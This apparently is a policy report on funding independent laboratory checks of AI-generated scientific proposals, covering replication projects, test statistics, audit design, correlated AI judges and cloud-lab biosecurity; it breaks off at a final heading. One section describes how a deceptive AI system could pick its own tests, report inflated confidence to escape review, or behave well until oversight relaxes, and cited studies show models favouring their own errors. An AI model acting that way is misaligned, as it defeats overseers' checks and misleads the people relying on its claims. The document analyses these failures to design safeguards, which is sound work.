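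The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, which began in 2018, sampled the country's biomedical papers instead of choosing famous ones. Its organisers looked for experiments that used one of three common methods: a cell viability test, a measurement of gene activity, or a maze that tests anxiety in rodents. They planned to repeat each of 60 experiments at three laboratories. In 2025 they reported valid replications of 47 experiments. The pandemic had disrupted the work, and an independent committee had excluded replications with problems such as departures from the plan.

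Between 15% and 45% of the Brazilian experiments replicated, depending on the criterion, and the original effects were on average about 60% larger than those in the replications. The Serrapilheira Institute, a private Brazilian science funder, paid for the project. The laboratories contributed their own staff and equipment, so a funder who had to hire everyone would pay more than the institute did. Choosing a few common methods was sensible because it let more than 50 laboratories take part without learning new techniques. A consortium that checks AI-proposed drugs could start with the cell viability test used in this project.

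The third project, SCORE, began in 2019 at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which wanted software that could estimate how much confidence a published claim deserves. The project replicated studies to check the software's estimates. In 2026, the Center for Open Science published replications of 164 social science papers, and 49% held up. According to Reason magazine, the grant was $7.6 million, which is about $46,000 per paper if all of it went to replication.

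SCORE's organisers started with a much larger pool of papers and repeated those for which they could find a willing team and suitable data. Their completion rate is therefore hard to compare with the cancer project's 26%, and a study that needed ten years of follow-up had little chance of inclusion. They also compared 13 ways of judging success, which gave success rates from 29% to 75%. A consortium that picked its criterion after seeing the data could report almost any rate in that range.

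A failed replication does not prove that the original was wrong. *How Research Funders Can Support Replication* (2026), an article in Issues in Science and Technology about the Dutch Research Council's ten years of replication grants, points out that the replicators may have made a mistake or the effect may depend on local circumstances. Running the replication at several sites with good controls helps to separate these explanations.

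### What one and two positive tests are worth

The earlier example of two laboratories assumed that 10% of proposals were true. Suppose instead that only 5% are. This is not especially pessimistic, since fewer than 4% of the molecules in the first CACHE challenge appeared to bind even in the first round. The test again has 80% power (the share of true proposals that pass) and a 5% false-positive rate.

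In an example with 1,000 proposals, 50 are true and 950 are false. On average, 40 true and 47.5 false proposals pass a first laboratory's test, so a proposal that passes has a 46% chance of being true (40 ÷ 87.5). If a second, independent laboratory tests everything that passed, an average of 32 true and about 2.4 false proposals pass again, which raises the chance to 93%.

The same calculation is simpler with odds:

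odds after a positive test = odds before × power ÷ false-positive rate

Here each positive result multiplies the odds by 16 (80 ÷ 5), so the odds rise from 1 to 19 at the start to 16 to 19 after one positive and 256 to 19 after two. The second round also costs much less than the first, because only about 88 of the 1,000 proposals need it.

The table shows how quickly the benefit shrinks when the tests are weaker or share a flaw. A single test has a 5% false-positive rate throughout.

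| Kind of test | Chance of truth after one positive | After two |
|---|---|---|
| 80% power, unrelated errors | 46% | 93% |
| 50% power, unrelated errors | 34% | 84% |
| 20% power, unrelated errors | 17% | 46% |
| 80% power, a shared flaw passes a fifth of the false positives again | 46% | 74% |
| 80% power, a shared flaw passes half of the false positives again | 46% | 56% |

Two positive results at 20% power are no stronger evidence for a proposal than one at 80% power. Also, only two of the 50 true proposals would pass both of the weaker tests.

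If a consortium picks a sample size that gives 80% power for the published effect, and the real effect is half as large, the replication will have only about 29% power. Restoring 80% would take four times as many samples. Original effects were too large in all three projects, so a consortium should choose a sample size that can detect the smallest effect that would matter to users, even though this costs more.

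Replication is less likely to reveal a flaw that all the laboratories share. Many laboratories measure cell growth with a yellow dye that living cells turn purple. A drug that reacts with the dye can distort the reading, and every laboratory that uses the dye will then get the same wrong answer. Counting the cells under a microscope at the second site would help more than adding a third site that uses the same dye.

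One failed replication should not be treated as proof that a proposal is false. A proposal that passes its first test and fails its second still has a 15% chance of being true, three times the starting figure, because a fifth of true proposals fail any given test. If someone is about to use the proposal, a third test is worth paying for, since a positive result would raise the chance to 74%.

### US government programmes

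Public funding could make a private consortium unnecessary. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, came close to providing it in 2026. The original plan for its new programme, R3PEATS, was built around replication centres, but the final version dropped them.

| Version | Five-year budget | Set aside for replication centres |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | $175M | $100M |
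| May 2026 | $162M | $74M |
| September 2026 | $174M | None |

The May plan, NIH's *R3PEATS* (2026), described four centres, each specialising in a type of method such as cell tests or data science. They would have spent the first year planning and started experiments in the second, setting thresholds for success and failure before each one. The accompanying slides, NIH's *R3PEATS Program* (2026), suggested using the centres to validate AI models on new datasets and to confirm high-profile results before they reach the clinic. Both uses would suit a funder worried about people acting on unchecked proposals.

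NIH's advisory council voted in May to defer the plan. *NIH Council of Councils Discusses Emerging Priorities* (Neely, 2026) reports that members questioned whether the plan was feasible and whether anyone could measure its results. *Council of Councils Meeting* (NIH, 2026) lists a vote on a revised version for 10 September, and NIH announced the $174 million programme that month. It includes $45 million for "multi-team triangulation", $42.4 million for "grassroots rigor projects" and $38.25 million for awards to "rigor scholars", and most of the rest pays for a network.

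An opinion piece in Reason argues that NIH asked its own grantees whether it should check their work, and that they refused. The council consists largely of researchers whom NIH funds, and some members worried that replications would "re-adjudicate established science". But a programme can pay for replications without a budget line for them. Triangulation usually means testing one question with several methods, which can catch shared flaws that exact repeats would miss. Until NIH shows which projects it is paying for, a private funder should not assume that any of them will check AI proposals.

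A philanthropist could use the abandoned plan, since NIH has already worked out much of the design. Each centre would have cost about $18.6 million over five years. If a centre spent half of that on replications at $50,000 each, it could complete about 37 a year.

An earlier NIH scheme, launched in 2024, has flaws that new programs should avoid. A researcher with an NIH grant nominates a preclinical study, and a contract laboratory repeats it. The Good Science Project's *A Tentative Venture into Replication at NIH* complains that the scheme offers only $50,000 per study and in practice lets applicants replicate only their own work, because they have to supply the protocols and materials. SPARC's *NIH Common Fund's REPLICATION TO ENHANCE RESEARCH IMPACT INITIATIVE* explains that this funding covers the applicant's preparation, while NIH hires the contract laboratory itself and won't publish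 results without consent.

The people who run the experiment have no stake in the result, but an interested party picks the study, and a failed replication may stay private. One contractor had completed eight replications by May 2026. Still, some replications address questions that doctors would want answered before treating patients. The NIH Common Fund's *Funded Research* lists a replication of gene editing for liver disease in primates and another of tests for unintended cuts by CRISPR, the gene-editing tool.

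The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) launched a more ambitious programme, the Intelligent Generator of Research (IGoR), on 5 May 2026, according to HHS's *ARPA-H Launches New Program to Deliver Rigorous, Gold-Standard Research Faster* (2026). Teams will build AI-driven models of disease that suggest experiments, write protocols that any qualified laboratory can follow, and set up networks of laboratories to run them. The results will then improve the models. Almeida (2026) reports in *ARPA-H's IGoR Program* that the agency expected to make about three awards for the five-year programme, with full proposals due on 6 August. The awards are negotiated agreements rather than grants of a fixed size, so it is hard to estimate the total cost from the number of awards.

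IGoR's rules address the problem that stopped so many cancer replications. Each team must run protocols from at least one other team by the programme's second phase, according to ARPA-H's *IGoR Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*. Laboratories must also have a type of measurement in common, so the teams can see how much results vary between sites. A separate partner will validate the system.

Even so, IGoR pays the same teams to generate hypotheses and to test them. A result from a team's own network would still need an outside check, and better AI models may add proposals as fast as the laboratories can test them. The protocols may be the most useful part for everyone else, because an independent consortium could run them without reconstructing the methods from a paper.

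### Whether these methods suit AI proposals

The three large projects repeated existing studies. An AI proposal may never have been tested, in which case there is no working protocol, no original effect to compare with and no author to contact. The consortium then has to run the first test before anyone can replicate it. It could ask the AI system for a protocol, but the system may invent a plausible step that doesn't work, or steer the test toward conditions that favour its proposal. A specialist should write the protocol or at least check it, which adds to the cost.

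AI developers can also keep much better records than the cancer researchers did. They can save the model version, the data, the code and every candidate the system rejected. The rejected candidates matter because the best of 10,000 may have scored high by luck. A funder could refuse to pay for a test until the developer hands over all of these records.

The harder problem is volume. The whole R3PEATS budget would buy about 3,480 replications at $50,000 each, or 58 a month for five years. In the earlier example, people wanted to act on 80 AI proposals a month, so a consortium that put every one through a full multi-site study would soon have its own backlog.

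Testing AI proposals in stages would help. NIH's Stroke Preclinical Assessment Network, which began in 2019, had six laboratories test possible stroke treatments in 2,615 rodents under a common protocol. The network reviewed the results at four stages and could drop a treatment at any of them if it was unlikely to work. This design suits AI proposals better than the cancer project's because it starts with candidates instead of published findings.

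Suppose a consortium receives 60 proposals, of which 5% are true, and a first test costs $20,000. Testing all 60 at one site costs $1.2 million, and about five pass. Repeating those five at two more sites, with larger samples at $50,000 per site, adds $500,000, for a total of $1.7 million. Running even the $20,000 test on all 60 proposals at three sites would cost $3.6 million, more than twice as much. But the staged approach misses about one in five of the true proposals, because the first test wrongly rejects them.

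AI can make some replications much faster. WashU (2026) describes LATCH, a system that turns a plain-language question into an analysis of patients' electronic health records. Its developers replicated findings from 20 published diabetes studies in three to 15 minutes each, and won a $50,000 prize from NIH. Faster analysis doesn't remove the bias that arises when doctors give a drug mainly to stronger patients, so LATCH is best for finding weak claims early and for checking whether an earlier analysis gives the same result in other records.

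### The objection that most claims don't matter

Critics of replication can reasonably ask why anyone should spend $50,000 to learn that a paper nobody uses is wrong. If people intended to act on 8% of proposals, as in the earlier example, a consortium that chose proposals at random would spend about $625,000 for each one it checked that mattered. Some of NIH's advisers also feared that replications would "disincentivize innovative research".

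Replication is more likely to be worth its cost when funders choose carefully which results to test. In 2012, the drug company Amgen reported that it had tried to confirm 53 breakthrough papers it was considering as a basis for new projects. Issues in Science and Technology recounts that only six held up, even though Amgen's scientists sometimes worked side by side with the original researchers. The checks were worth the money because Amgen was about to spend far more on developing drugs. Other companies benefited less because Amgen did not at first name the papers that had failed.

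In an interview quoted in *If Most Research Publications are Just Wrong, is that a Disaster?* (Taubes, 2026), NIH director Jay Bhattacharya says he wants scientists to identify the key ideas that need replication. This would avoid leaving the choice to a small committee, but scientists will tend to nominate ideas that matter to other scientists. A safety funder would do better to choose claims by the expected loss if people act on them and they are wrong, and to add a small random sample of the remaining claims to estimate how often they fail to replicate.

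The cancer project used citations and readership to find influential papers. Those measures are easy to collect but take time to accumulate, so they would not have picked out vorinostat for liver fibrosis in the week its results appeared, when a doctor could already have prescribed it.

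## Deciding what to test and keeping the test independent

When an AI system proposes a new use for a drug that doctors can already prescribe, such as vorinostat, a test programme should test that proposal first. If people intend to act on 80 proposals a month and laboratories can test 50, somebody has to decide which 30 will go untested. Neither the developer nor the AI system should make that decision or control the tests.

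### From a register entry to a full test

The programme first registers the proposal, recording the exact claim, the AI system and version that produced it, who plans to act on it and how soon. Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, recommends stating both the claim the evidence supports and the stronger claim it does not. For vorinostat, the supported claim is that the drug reduced scarring in clusters of liver cells, and the unsupported one is that it helps patients. Writing both down makes it harder to slide from the first to the second, a shift Li calls "claim drift".

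Next, staff run an inexpensive screen in which they search for earlier tests of the same idea, repeat the calculations and look for hazardous requests. AI can help with this, but it misses a lot. *The Verification Bottleneck*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICLR, reports that current AI systems detect 21% of manuscript errors. For *FLAWS* (2025), researchers had AI models insert errors into scientific papers and then asked models to find them. The best model found 39.1%, even with ten guesses per paper.

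Newer models probably find more, but they still struggle with a related task. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) tested whether models could reach the conclusions of 185 recent medical reviews. The best of seven models scored 0.411 in September 2026, where 1 would mean stating every correct fact and no incorrect ones. A programme can therefore use an AI screen to flag proposals for attention, but it shouldn't use one to clear them.

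Staff then estimate how much harm would follow if people acted on the proposal and it was wrong. They choose which proposals get a laboratory test largely on the basis of this estimate.

The proposals at the top of the list usually get a small test before a full one. Suppose a full test costs $50,000, and a $5,000 test catches half of the bad proposals. If 80% of proposals are bad, the small test stops 40% of all proposals and saves an average of $20,000 per proposal, four times its cost. If only 10% are bad, it stops 5% and saves $2,500, half its cost. A programme should go straight to the full test when a proposal is probably right but a mistake would be very expensive.

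*The Verification Bottleneck* proposes "verification cascades", in which a claim's official status depends on how thoroughly people have checked it. Claims from AI systems would start as provisional, with explicit conditions for raising or lowering that status. A programme could label each proposal "registered", "passed one test" or "replicated", so a doctor could see that vorinostat for fibrosis had not yet passed a trial.

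### Ranking by expected loss

A simple way to rank proposals is to estimate how much loss each dollar of testing would avoid:

loss avoided per dollar = chance the proposal is wrong × loss if people act on it ÷ cost of the test

| Proposal (hypothetical) | Chance it is wrong | Loss if wrong | Cost of test | Loss avoided per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire-resistant coating for apartment blocks | 10% | $10 million | $50,000 | $20 |
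| Longer-lasting printer ink | 50% | $100,000 | $10,000 | $5 |
| New dye for one laboratory | 90% | $20,000 | $30,000 | $0.60 |

The coating comes first for testing, although it is the least likely to be wrong. The dye is almost certainly wrong, but testing it would cost more than the mistake. A programme that measured its success by the number of errors it found would test them in the opposite order.

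The ranking also holds when the estimates are fairly inaccurate. The coating would tie with the ink only if its chance of being wrong were 2.5% rather than 10%, so staff can often rank proposals without precise estimates. They should get the estimates from people who won't profit from the product, because a developer that wants to avoid a test has a reason to understate the possible loss.

The formula assumes the test is decisive, meaning it always catches a bad proposal, never rejects a good one, and delivers its result in time for people to act on it. Real tests fall short of this, which reduces the loss avoided. If the coating test catches 80% of failures and builders heed three-quarters of its warnings, the loss avoided falls from $20 to $12 per dollar. If the danger is that the coating decays over ten years and a quick test catches only 15% of such failures, the figure falls to $3 even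 if builders heed every warning, and the ink should be tested first.

False alarms also cause losses. If the test wrongly rejects 5% of good coatings, and a good coating is worth $2 million, the expected loss from false alarms is $90,000 (90% × 5% × $2 million). That is small next to the $1 million expected loss from an untested coating, but for a drug that would save many lives, the loss from false alarms could outweigh the benefit of the test.

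### Panels, markets, auctions and lotteries

Expert panels are the familiar way to make these estimates. A toxicologist can tell that a solvent is more worrying than its formula suggests, and a panel can explain its decision to the people it turns down. But panels are slow. If four experts each spend an hour on every proposal, 80 proposals a month take 320 hours, or the time of two full-time specialists. In a small field, the experts may also work or compete with the developers.

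Prediction markets could estimate the chance that a proposal is wrong. Traders buy a contract that pays $1 if a claim passes its test, so a price of 30 cents suggests a 30% chance of passing. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) compared such markets with a statistical estimate called predictive power for forecasting replications. It scored each method by the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so a perfect method would score 0 and always answering 50% would score 0.25. The markets scored 0.220 and the statistical estimate 0.216, and the markets were also too optimistic.

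Neither method did much better than a coin toss on that measure, so a funder ranking published findings could use the statistical estimate and save the expense of a market. The estimate requires a published result, so it can't be used for untested proposals.

Another weakness of markets is that developers could manipulate prices to avoid a test if those prices decide what gets tested. A developer that doubts its claim could buy contracts until the price reaches 95 cents. The programme would conclude that the claim is probably sound and test something else. The market would then have to refund the bets because no test had settled them, so the developer would have avoided the test for free. The programme can make this riskier for developers by testing some high-priced claims at random.

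Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind go further and propose a market in which AI systems do most of the trading. A developer would first log a time-stamped record of its hypothesis. AI critics would then stake money or computing credits on whether the hypothesis is sound and practical, and laboratories would buy the right to test it. If the hypothesis passed, its originator would automatically receive a payment. They warn that one trader could pose as thousands of agents to push up a price, and they want strict identity checks to prevent this.

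They also suggest auctions for laboratory time. In an ordinary auction, a team might win an hour on a spectrometer but lose the bidding for the chemicals it needs. A *combinatorial* auction lets the team place a single bid for both and pay only if it wins both.

That is a sensible way to sell machine time but a poor way to choose which claims to check, because, like user fees at a cloud laboratory, it favours developers who hope for a good result. A safety funder could instead choose claims by expected loss and then ask qualified laboratories to bid for the work.

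Lotteries cost almost nothing to run and are hard to manipulate, but they use none of what people know about the proposals. They work best when the proposals' expected losses are too close to tell apart. If 20 proposals are roughly tied for the last ten places, drawing lots is fairer and quicker than holding another meeting.

A reasonable programme would use a small panel to estimate losses. Where similar claims have a track record, it would use statistics or a market to estimate the chance of error. It would break ties by lottery.

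### Why an AI system must not choose its own tests

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 claims, 20 of them false, and a laboratory can test 50. If the system chooses the 50, it can pick ones it has good reason to think are true. All 50 pass, and people conclude the other 950 are safe too. An honest system might do something similar by accident if it preferred claims easy to test.

Less obvious forms of control cause the same problem. Mo suggests a sensible division of labour, with automated checks for everything, human inspection of flagged items and a random sample, and full review for high-stakes claims. But Mo would also call in a human when an agent's confidence drops below a set level and give lighter oversight to agents that people have already verified extensively. A deceptive system could report high confidence to avoid review, or behave well until oversight became lighter.

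Random auditing prevents the system from choosing which claims are tested. If 20 claims are false and the laboratory tests each claim with a probability of 5%, the chance that it misses all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 36%. With a perfect test, it therefore has a 64% chance of catching at least one. If the test catches only 80% of false claims, that chance falls to 56%.

| Share of claims tested | Catches at least one of 20 false claims | Of five | A single false claim |
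|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 23% | 5% |
| 10% | 88% | 41% | 10% |
| 20% | 99% | 67% | 20% |

The last column shows why auditing can't replace ranking by expected loss. If one claim in 1,000 could kill people, a random 5% audit will miss it 19 times out of 20. A programme might use 40 of its 50 monthly tests on the proposals with the highest expected loss and choose proposals for the other ten at random.

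Catching one false claim also leaves about 19 others in use. An audit improves safety only if a failure triggers a response, such as pausing the use of similar claims from the same system while the laboratory tests more of them. Even if 50 random tests find no errors, the true error rate could be nearly 6%.

The draw should happen after the developer has registered its claims, so that nobody can tailor them to the audit. Companies also need to face a penalty large enough to make up for the low chance of an audit, though a fine may not deter an AI system at all. If skipping its own checks on a claim saves a company $10,000 and the audit covers 5% of claims, the penalty for a failure has to exceed $200,000 before skipping them loses money on average.

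### When two checks make the same mistake

A second check adds less when it shares flaws with the first, as in the replication examples. To calculate how many errors get past both, let *m* be the share of errors that each check misses and *r* the correlation between their misses, which is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when they always coincide:

share that both miss = *m*² + *r* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

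If two checks each miss 10% of errors and their misses are unrelated, both will miss 1% of errors. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both will miss 5.5%, so 55 of 1,000 dangerous proposals would get through instead of 10.

Correlations this high occur among AI systems. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked AI judges which of two chatbot answers was better and compared the verdicts with trusted labels. Three judges from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each right 91% to 93% of the time. But the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

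Hossain and colleagues convert this correlation into an effective number of judges, *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*), which is the number of independent judges that would give as much information about the average error rate. The three judges count as 1.4. Adding more judges with the same correlation hardly helps, since even 100 would count as 1.8. The AI traders in a hypothesis market could have the same problem, so an active market could contain fewer than two independent opinions.

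Choosing a different supplier may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they have the same developer or underlying architecture, and when they are more accurate. But in the experiments by Hossain and colleagues, leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as Google's Gemini models did with each other. Adding five weaker models to six leading models from three companies doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but the majority vote of all 11 was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the six alone.

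Judging chatbot answers is different from judging drugs or materials, so a funder shouldn't apply these exact correlations to scientific proposals. The pattern is still a good reason to prefer a laboratory test over another AI opinion, because what happens in a furnace or a cell culture doesn't depend on the models' training data.

Having the same model propose and judge is even worse. In *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six small open-weight models answered questions about medical images and then judged their own answers in a fresh session. The models accepted 71% of their wrong answers. All six also favoured their own mistakes over other models', without being told which model had written which answer.

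The odds that a judge accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the judge had produced the answer itself. A judge that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would therefore accept between 70% and 89% of its own.

Asking the model to solve the problem again without showing it the first answer didn't help much, because the model made the same or a compatible mistake 79% of the time. When Jin and colleagues let models revise their answers over five rounds, at least two-thirds of the initially wrong answers on every dataset ended up wrong and accepted. The models did better when they had to look for one specific visual detail that would distinguish the proposed answer from a rival. Larger models may be better at checking themselves, and other subjects may be easier, but a developer should have to demonstrate this before a programme relies on self-checking.

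Some programmes may hope to save money by using a cheap AI judge and sending only the doubtful cases to an expensive one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found only small gains from doing this in grading tasks. The expensive judges, which were language models, repeated nearly all of the errors that a cheaper kind of judge had made with confidence, so sending them those cases as well would have corrected few of the errors.

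*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) ranks checks by whether passing proves the claim and whether an AI system can pass even if the claim is false. It ranks formal proof checkers highest and a language model judging its own output lowest. The survey finds that most AI research agents work in fields where only the weaker kinds of check are available.

### Other threats to independence

A laboratory can favour a paying developer without falsifying anything. If the developer provides $2 million of the laboratory's annual income, the staff may repeat a disappointing test until it passes, or describe a failure as inconclusive. The developer can also try several laboratories and publish only the best result.

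Laboratories that work separately can still make the same mistake if they rely on the same data. Suppose a toxicity database wrongly lists a compound as harmless. If an AI system learns from the database and proposes the compound, and two laboratories then use the same database to decide which kinds of damage to look for, the error misleads all three. At least one laboratory should choose its measurements without using the developer's data.

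A biased protocol from an AI system can be hard to spot because each step looks reasonable. For example, the protocol might measure liver damage after 24 hours when the damage takes three days to appear. The specialist checking the protocol should therefore decide what to measure, and for how long, before reading it.

### Safeguards and what they cost

*Separate funding* means that someone other than the developer chooses and pays the laboratory. Developers can contribute to a common fund if they have no say in where the money goes. If the fund spends $5 million a year and employs three people at $200,000 each, administration takes 12% of its spending. The fund should pay laboratories the same whatever the result, because a safety funder hoping for alarming failures can also bias a laboratory.

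Tomašev and colleagues propose holding back some of a discovery's licensing income until an independent laboratory has replicated it. The market would pay for the replication, assign auditors at random and hide the originator's identity from them. These are good protections against collusion. But the income starts only when someone licenses the discovery, so people may already be using it when the replication begins. For a dangerous product, the developer should pay into a fund for replication before anyone uses it.

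*Blinding* requires someone outside the laboratory to prepare coded samples and keep the code, which might add a few days and a few thousand dollars. Complete blinding is sometimes unsafe, because anyone handling an explosive needs to know it is one. In that case, the person who prepares the samples can know what they are, while the person who interprets the data does not.

If a tenth of the samples are *controls of known outcome*, the laboratory can test a tenth fewer proposals. A few controls will reveal a broken instrument, but finding subtler problems takes more. For example, a programme needs about 50 samples known to be bad to distinguish a laboratory that passes 15% of bad samples from one that passes 5%. It could spread these samples over a year.

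Publishing negative results can spare other laboratories the same failures and improve later proposals. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* cites a 2016 experiment in which researchers trained a machine learning model on unpublished failed attempts to make crystals. The model was better than experienced chemists at predicting which conditions would work for new compounds.

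Writing up failures takes time, and companies dislike giving information to competitors. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a registry that charges for the details, but recognise that this could reward people for running worthless experiments or inventing failures to mislead rivals. They would require contributors to put down a deposit and forfeit it if an audit finds fraud. When a public or charitable funder has already paid for the test, free publication is simpler.

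*Human-readable protocols* let an outsider see what the laboratory did. Tomašev and colleagues want AI systems to exchange complete, machine-executable records, because ordinary papers leave out details that another laboratory needs, but they acknowledge that people may find such records illegible. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) also argues that ordinary papers make checks expensive, because they squeeze many steps of reasoning into a story. A programme can ask for the full machine record plus a few pages that a specialist could follow and challenge. Two days of a specialist's time at $800 a day would add $1,600 to each test, which is a lot for a $5,000 test but little for a $50,000 one.

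### Should AI systems have to register every hypothesis?

*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* proposes that AI systems register each hypothesis in a central public repository before they run any simulation or automated laboratory test. Registration is already compulsory for clinical trials. It would be easier for AI systems than for people because a short piece of code could file each hypothesis automatically. Skipping registration would then have to be deliberate.

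A register would expose selective reporting. If an AI system tests 1,000 useless drugs at the usual 5% significance level, about 50 will appear to work. A reader who sees only those 50 may be impressed, but one who also sees the 950 failures will recognise the 50 successes as luck. Random audits need a register too, because an auditor can't draw a fair sample from a list that the developer has edited.

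It could also prevent duplicate tests. In the same paper, 12 leading models from four companies generated new hypotheses based on published research. Hypotheses from different companies' models were almost as similar as repeated answers from one model. For materials papers, asking ten models instead of one raised the effective number of distinct ideas from 2.9 to only 3.6. If five companies are about to act on nearly the same proposal, one good test could serve all of them.

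The strongest practical objection to requiring registration before any simulation is volume. An AI system can produce thousands of hypotheses in an hour and simulate each one, so the register would fill with ideas that nobody intends to use. Developers could hide a worrying proposal among a million harmless ones. It is also unclear whether 10,000 small variations on one molecule count as one hypothesis or 10,000.

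Getting everyone to agree and comply would also be hard, as the paper acknowledges. Regulators can refuse to approve a drug whose trial nobody registered, but they have no similar power over a private company that simulates a new glue. A public list of hypotheses could also reveal trade secrets or dangerous ideas.

To help with secrecy, the developer could publish a *hash*, a short code calculated from the full record, as Tomašev and colleagues suggest for experiments. Nobody can work out the record from the hash, but any later change to the record would change the hash. Hashes can also reveal duplicates, but only if everyone describes their experiments in the same format.

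A narrower rule would keep most of the benefits. Developers would register a proposal when they ask for an outside test or when someone plans to act on it, and would state how many alternatives the system had generated and rejected. In the earlier example, the register would receive 80 entries a month instead of 1,000. Developers would also publish a hash of the complete log, so that an auditor could later demand the log and check the stated number. A funder can impose this rule now as a condition of paying for tests, but developers who never ask for a test will stay off the register unless a law requires otherwise.

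## Risks created by adding laboratory capacity

A cloud laboratory that tests enzymes for outsiders could also run a dangerous experiment for one of them. AI developers may use its results to train the systems whose proposals it checks, and shorter waits may attract enough new proposals to recreate the backlog. Funders can limit each of these risks but can't fully control any of them.

### Remote laboratories and people without laboratory skills

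Automated laboratories are dual-use because their robots carry out a protocol whatever its purpose. Brockmann, Héau and Maletta (2025), in *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem*, examine how someone might misuse one to help develop a chemical or biological weapon. A small group would need fewer skilled people, and a government could hide a secret programme behind a real university's account. But Brockmann and colleagues expect any help to be limited to development and testing. Producing a weapon in quantity and spreading it would still be hard, and an order for large amounts would probably be noticed.

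Cloud laboratories that do biology are still rare. *No there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that exaggerating the danger could alienate people whose help biosecurity needs. Funding measurements of crystals or semiconductors creates much less biosecurity risk than funding work on microbes.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with this kind of work. In the trial, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt five tasks that together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet. The others could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Neither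 group was taught how to do the tasks.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells (69% against 55%), though chance could explain that difference. The AI group also got further through most of the steps. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

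Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. It is therefore better evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models than against a moderate one. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

Access to a cloud laboratory might change this result. Participants had to work out what to do and then do it by hand, and robots could take over the manual work. Suppose a harmless laboratory job has five steps, and a beginner works out the right instructions for each step 70% of the time, or 90% with AI. The beginner then carries out each step correctly 60% of the time, while a robot does so 95% of the time.

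| Who carries out the steps | Finishes all five without AI | Finishes all five with AI |
|---|---|---|
| The beginner, by hand | 1.3% | 4.6% |
| Robots | 13% | 46% |

AI multiplies the chance of success by 3.5 in both rows. This adds about three successes per 100 people when they work by hand and 33 when they use robots. A trial of 153 people working by hand could easily miss the smaller increase, even if AI would have a large effect in an automated laboratory.

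The example leaves out retries and may overestimate how much the robots would help. In the trial, AI models often suggested the wrong genetic sequences and materials, and a robot would have used them too. Brockmann and colleagues add that users still need laboratory experience to plan an experiment and see where it might fail. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate the effect of AI combined with automated laboratory tools. A funder considering a biology laboratory could pay to repeat the trial with newer models, harmless tasks and robots.

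AI agents could also use the added laboratory capacity themselves. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents could take the first steps in operating biological software, which might reduce the expertise a person needs. An agent that can also order experiments could go from a design to a physical test without a scientist looking at either. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, there is no public evidence that an agent has started a biological weapons project by itself.

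### Controls on users and experiments

*Customer screening* means finding out who wants the experiment and why. Cloud laboratories generally ask for a name, an affiliation and payment details, but Brockmann and colleagues doubt that limited checks would stop a determined person who hides their identity. A RAND report summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* similarly concludes that access controls may stop individuals with few resources, but that governments and other well-resourced groups can get around them.

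*Order screening* checks the experiment itself, usually by comparing any genetic sequences with lists of known pathogens and toxins. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that fixed lists will not be enough once people can easily design organisms unlike any on them, though it considers designing such organisms well beyond current AI systems.

*Human approval* of hazardous protocols can catch what the software misses if reviewers have time to think. Suppose a laboratory receives 10,000 requests a year, one of them malicious, and its software flags 90% of malicious requests and 2% of harmless ones. Staff would review about 200 flagged requests, at most one of them malicious. At two hours each, the reviews would take 400 hours a year, which is manageable for a laboratory. Keeping reviewers attentive is harder, because someone who has approved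 150 harmless requests in a row may stop reading carefully.

Activity logs help when each request looks harmless but the whole series does not. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 2* recommends recording an agent's original objective, every change of plan, every tool it uses and every human approval. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026) lists checking such logs before DNA synthesis as a priority safeguard. But if nobody reads a log until after an incident, it only helps investigators. Someone who spreads requests across several companies may not look suspicious to any of them. RAND therefore wants a central system for sharing warning signs, though companies would have to trust it with their customers' confidential information.

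*Limits on AI agents* could require a named person to take responsibility for each agent, cap its spending and approve any experiment outside the original plan. But a laboratory often can't tell whether a person or an agent wrote the code it receives. A person can also lend their account to an agent or approve all of its requests.

A funder of verification can avoid much of this risk, because checking a claim doesn't require opening a laboratory to strangers. The funder can itself choose the claim, appoint a specialist it knows and send the protocol to the laboratory. The risk is greater when the funder pays for general remote access and hopes that some users will check claims.

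The programme should also refuse to test proposals that are safer left unverified. For example, if an AI system proposes a way to make a microbe more dangerous, an experiment that confirms the proposal produces the more dangerous microbe and shows others that the method works.

### What the rules require

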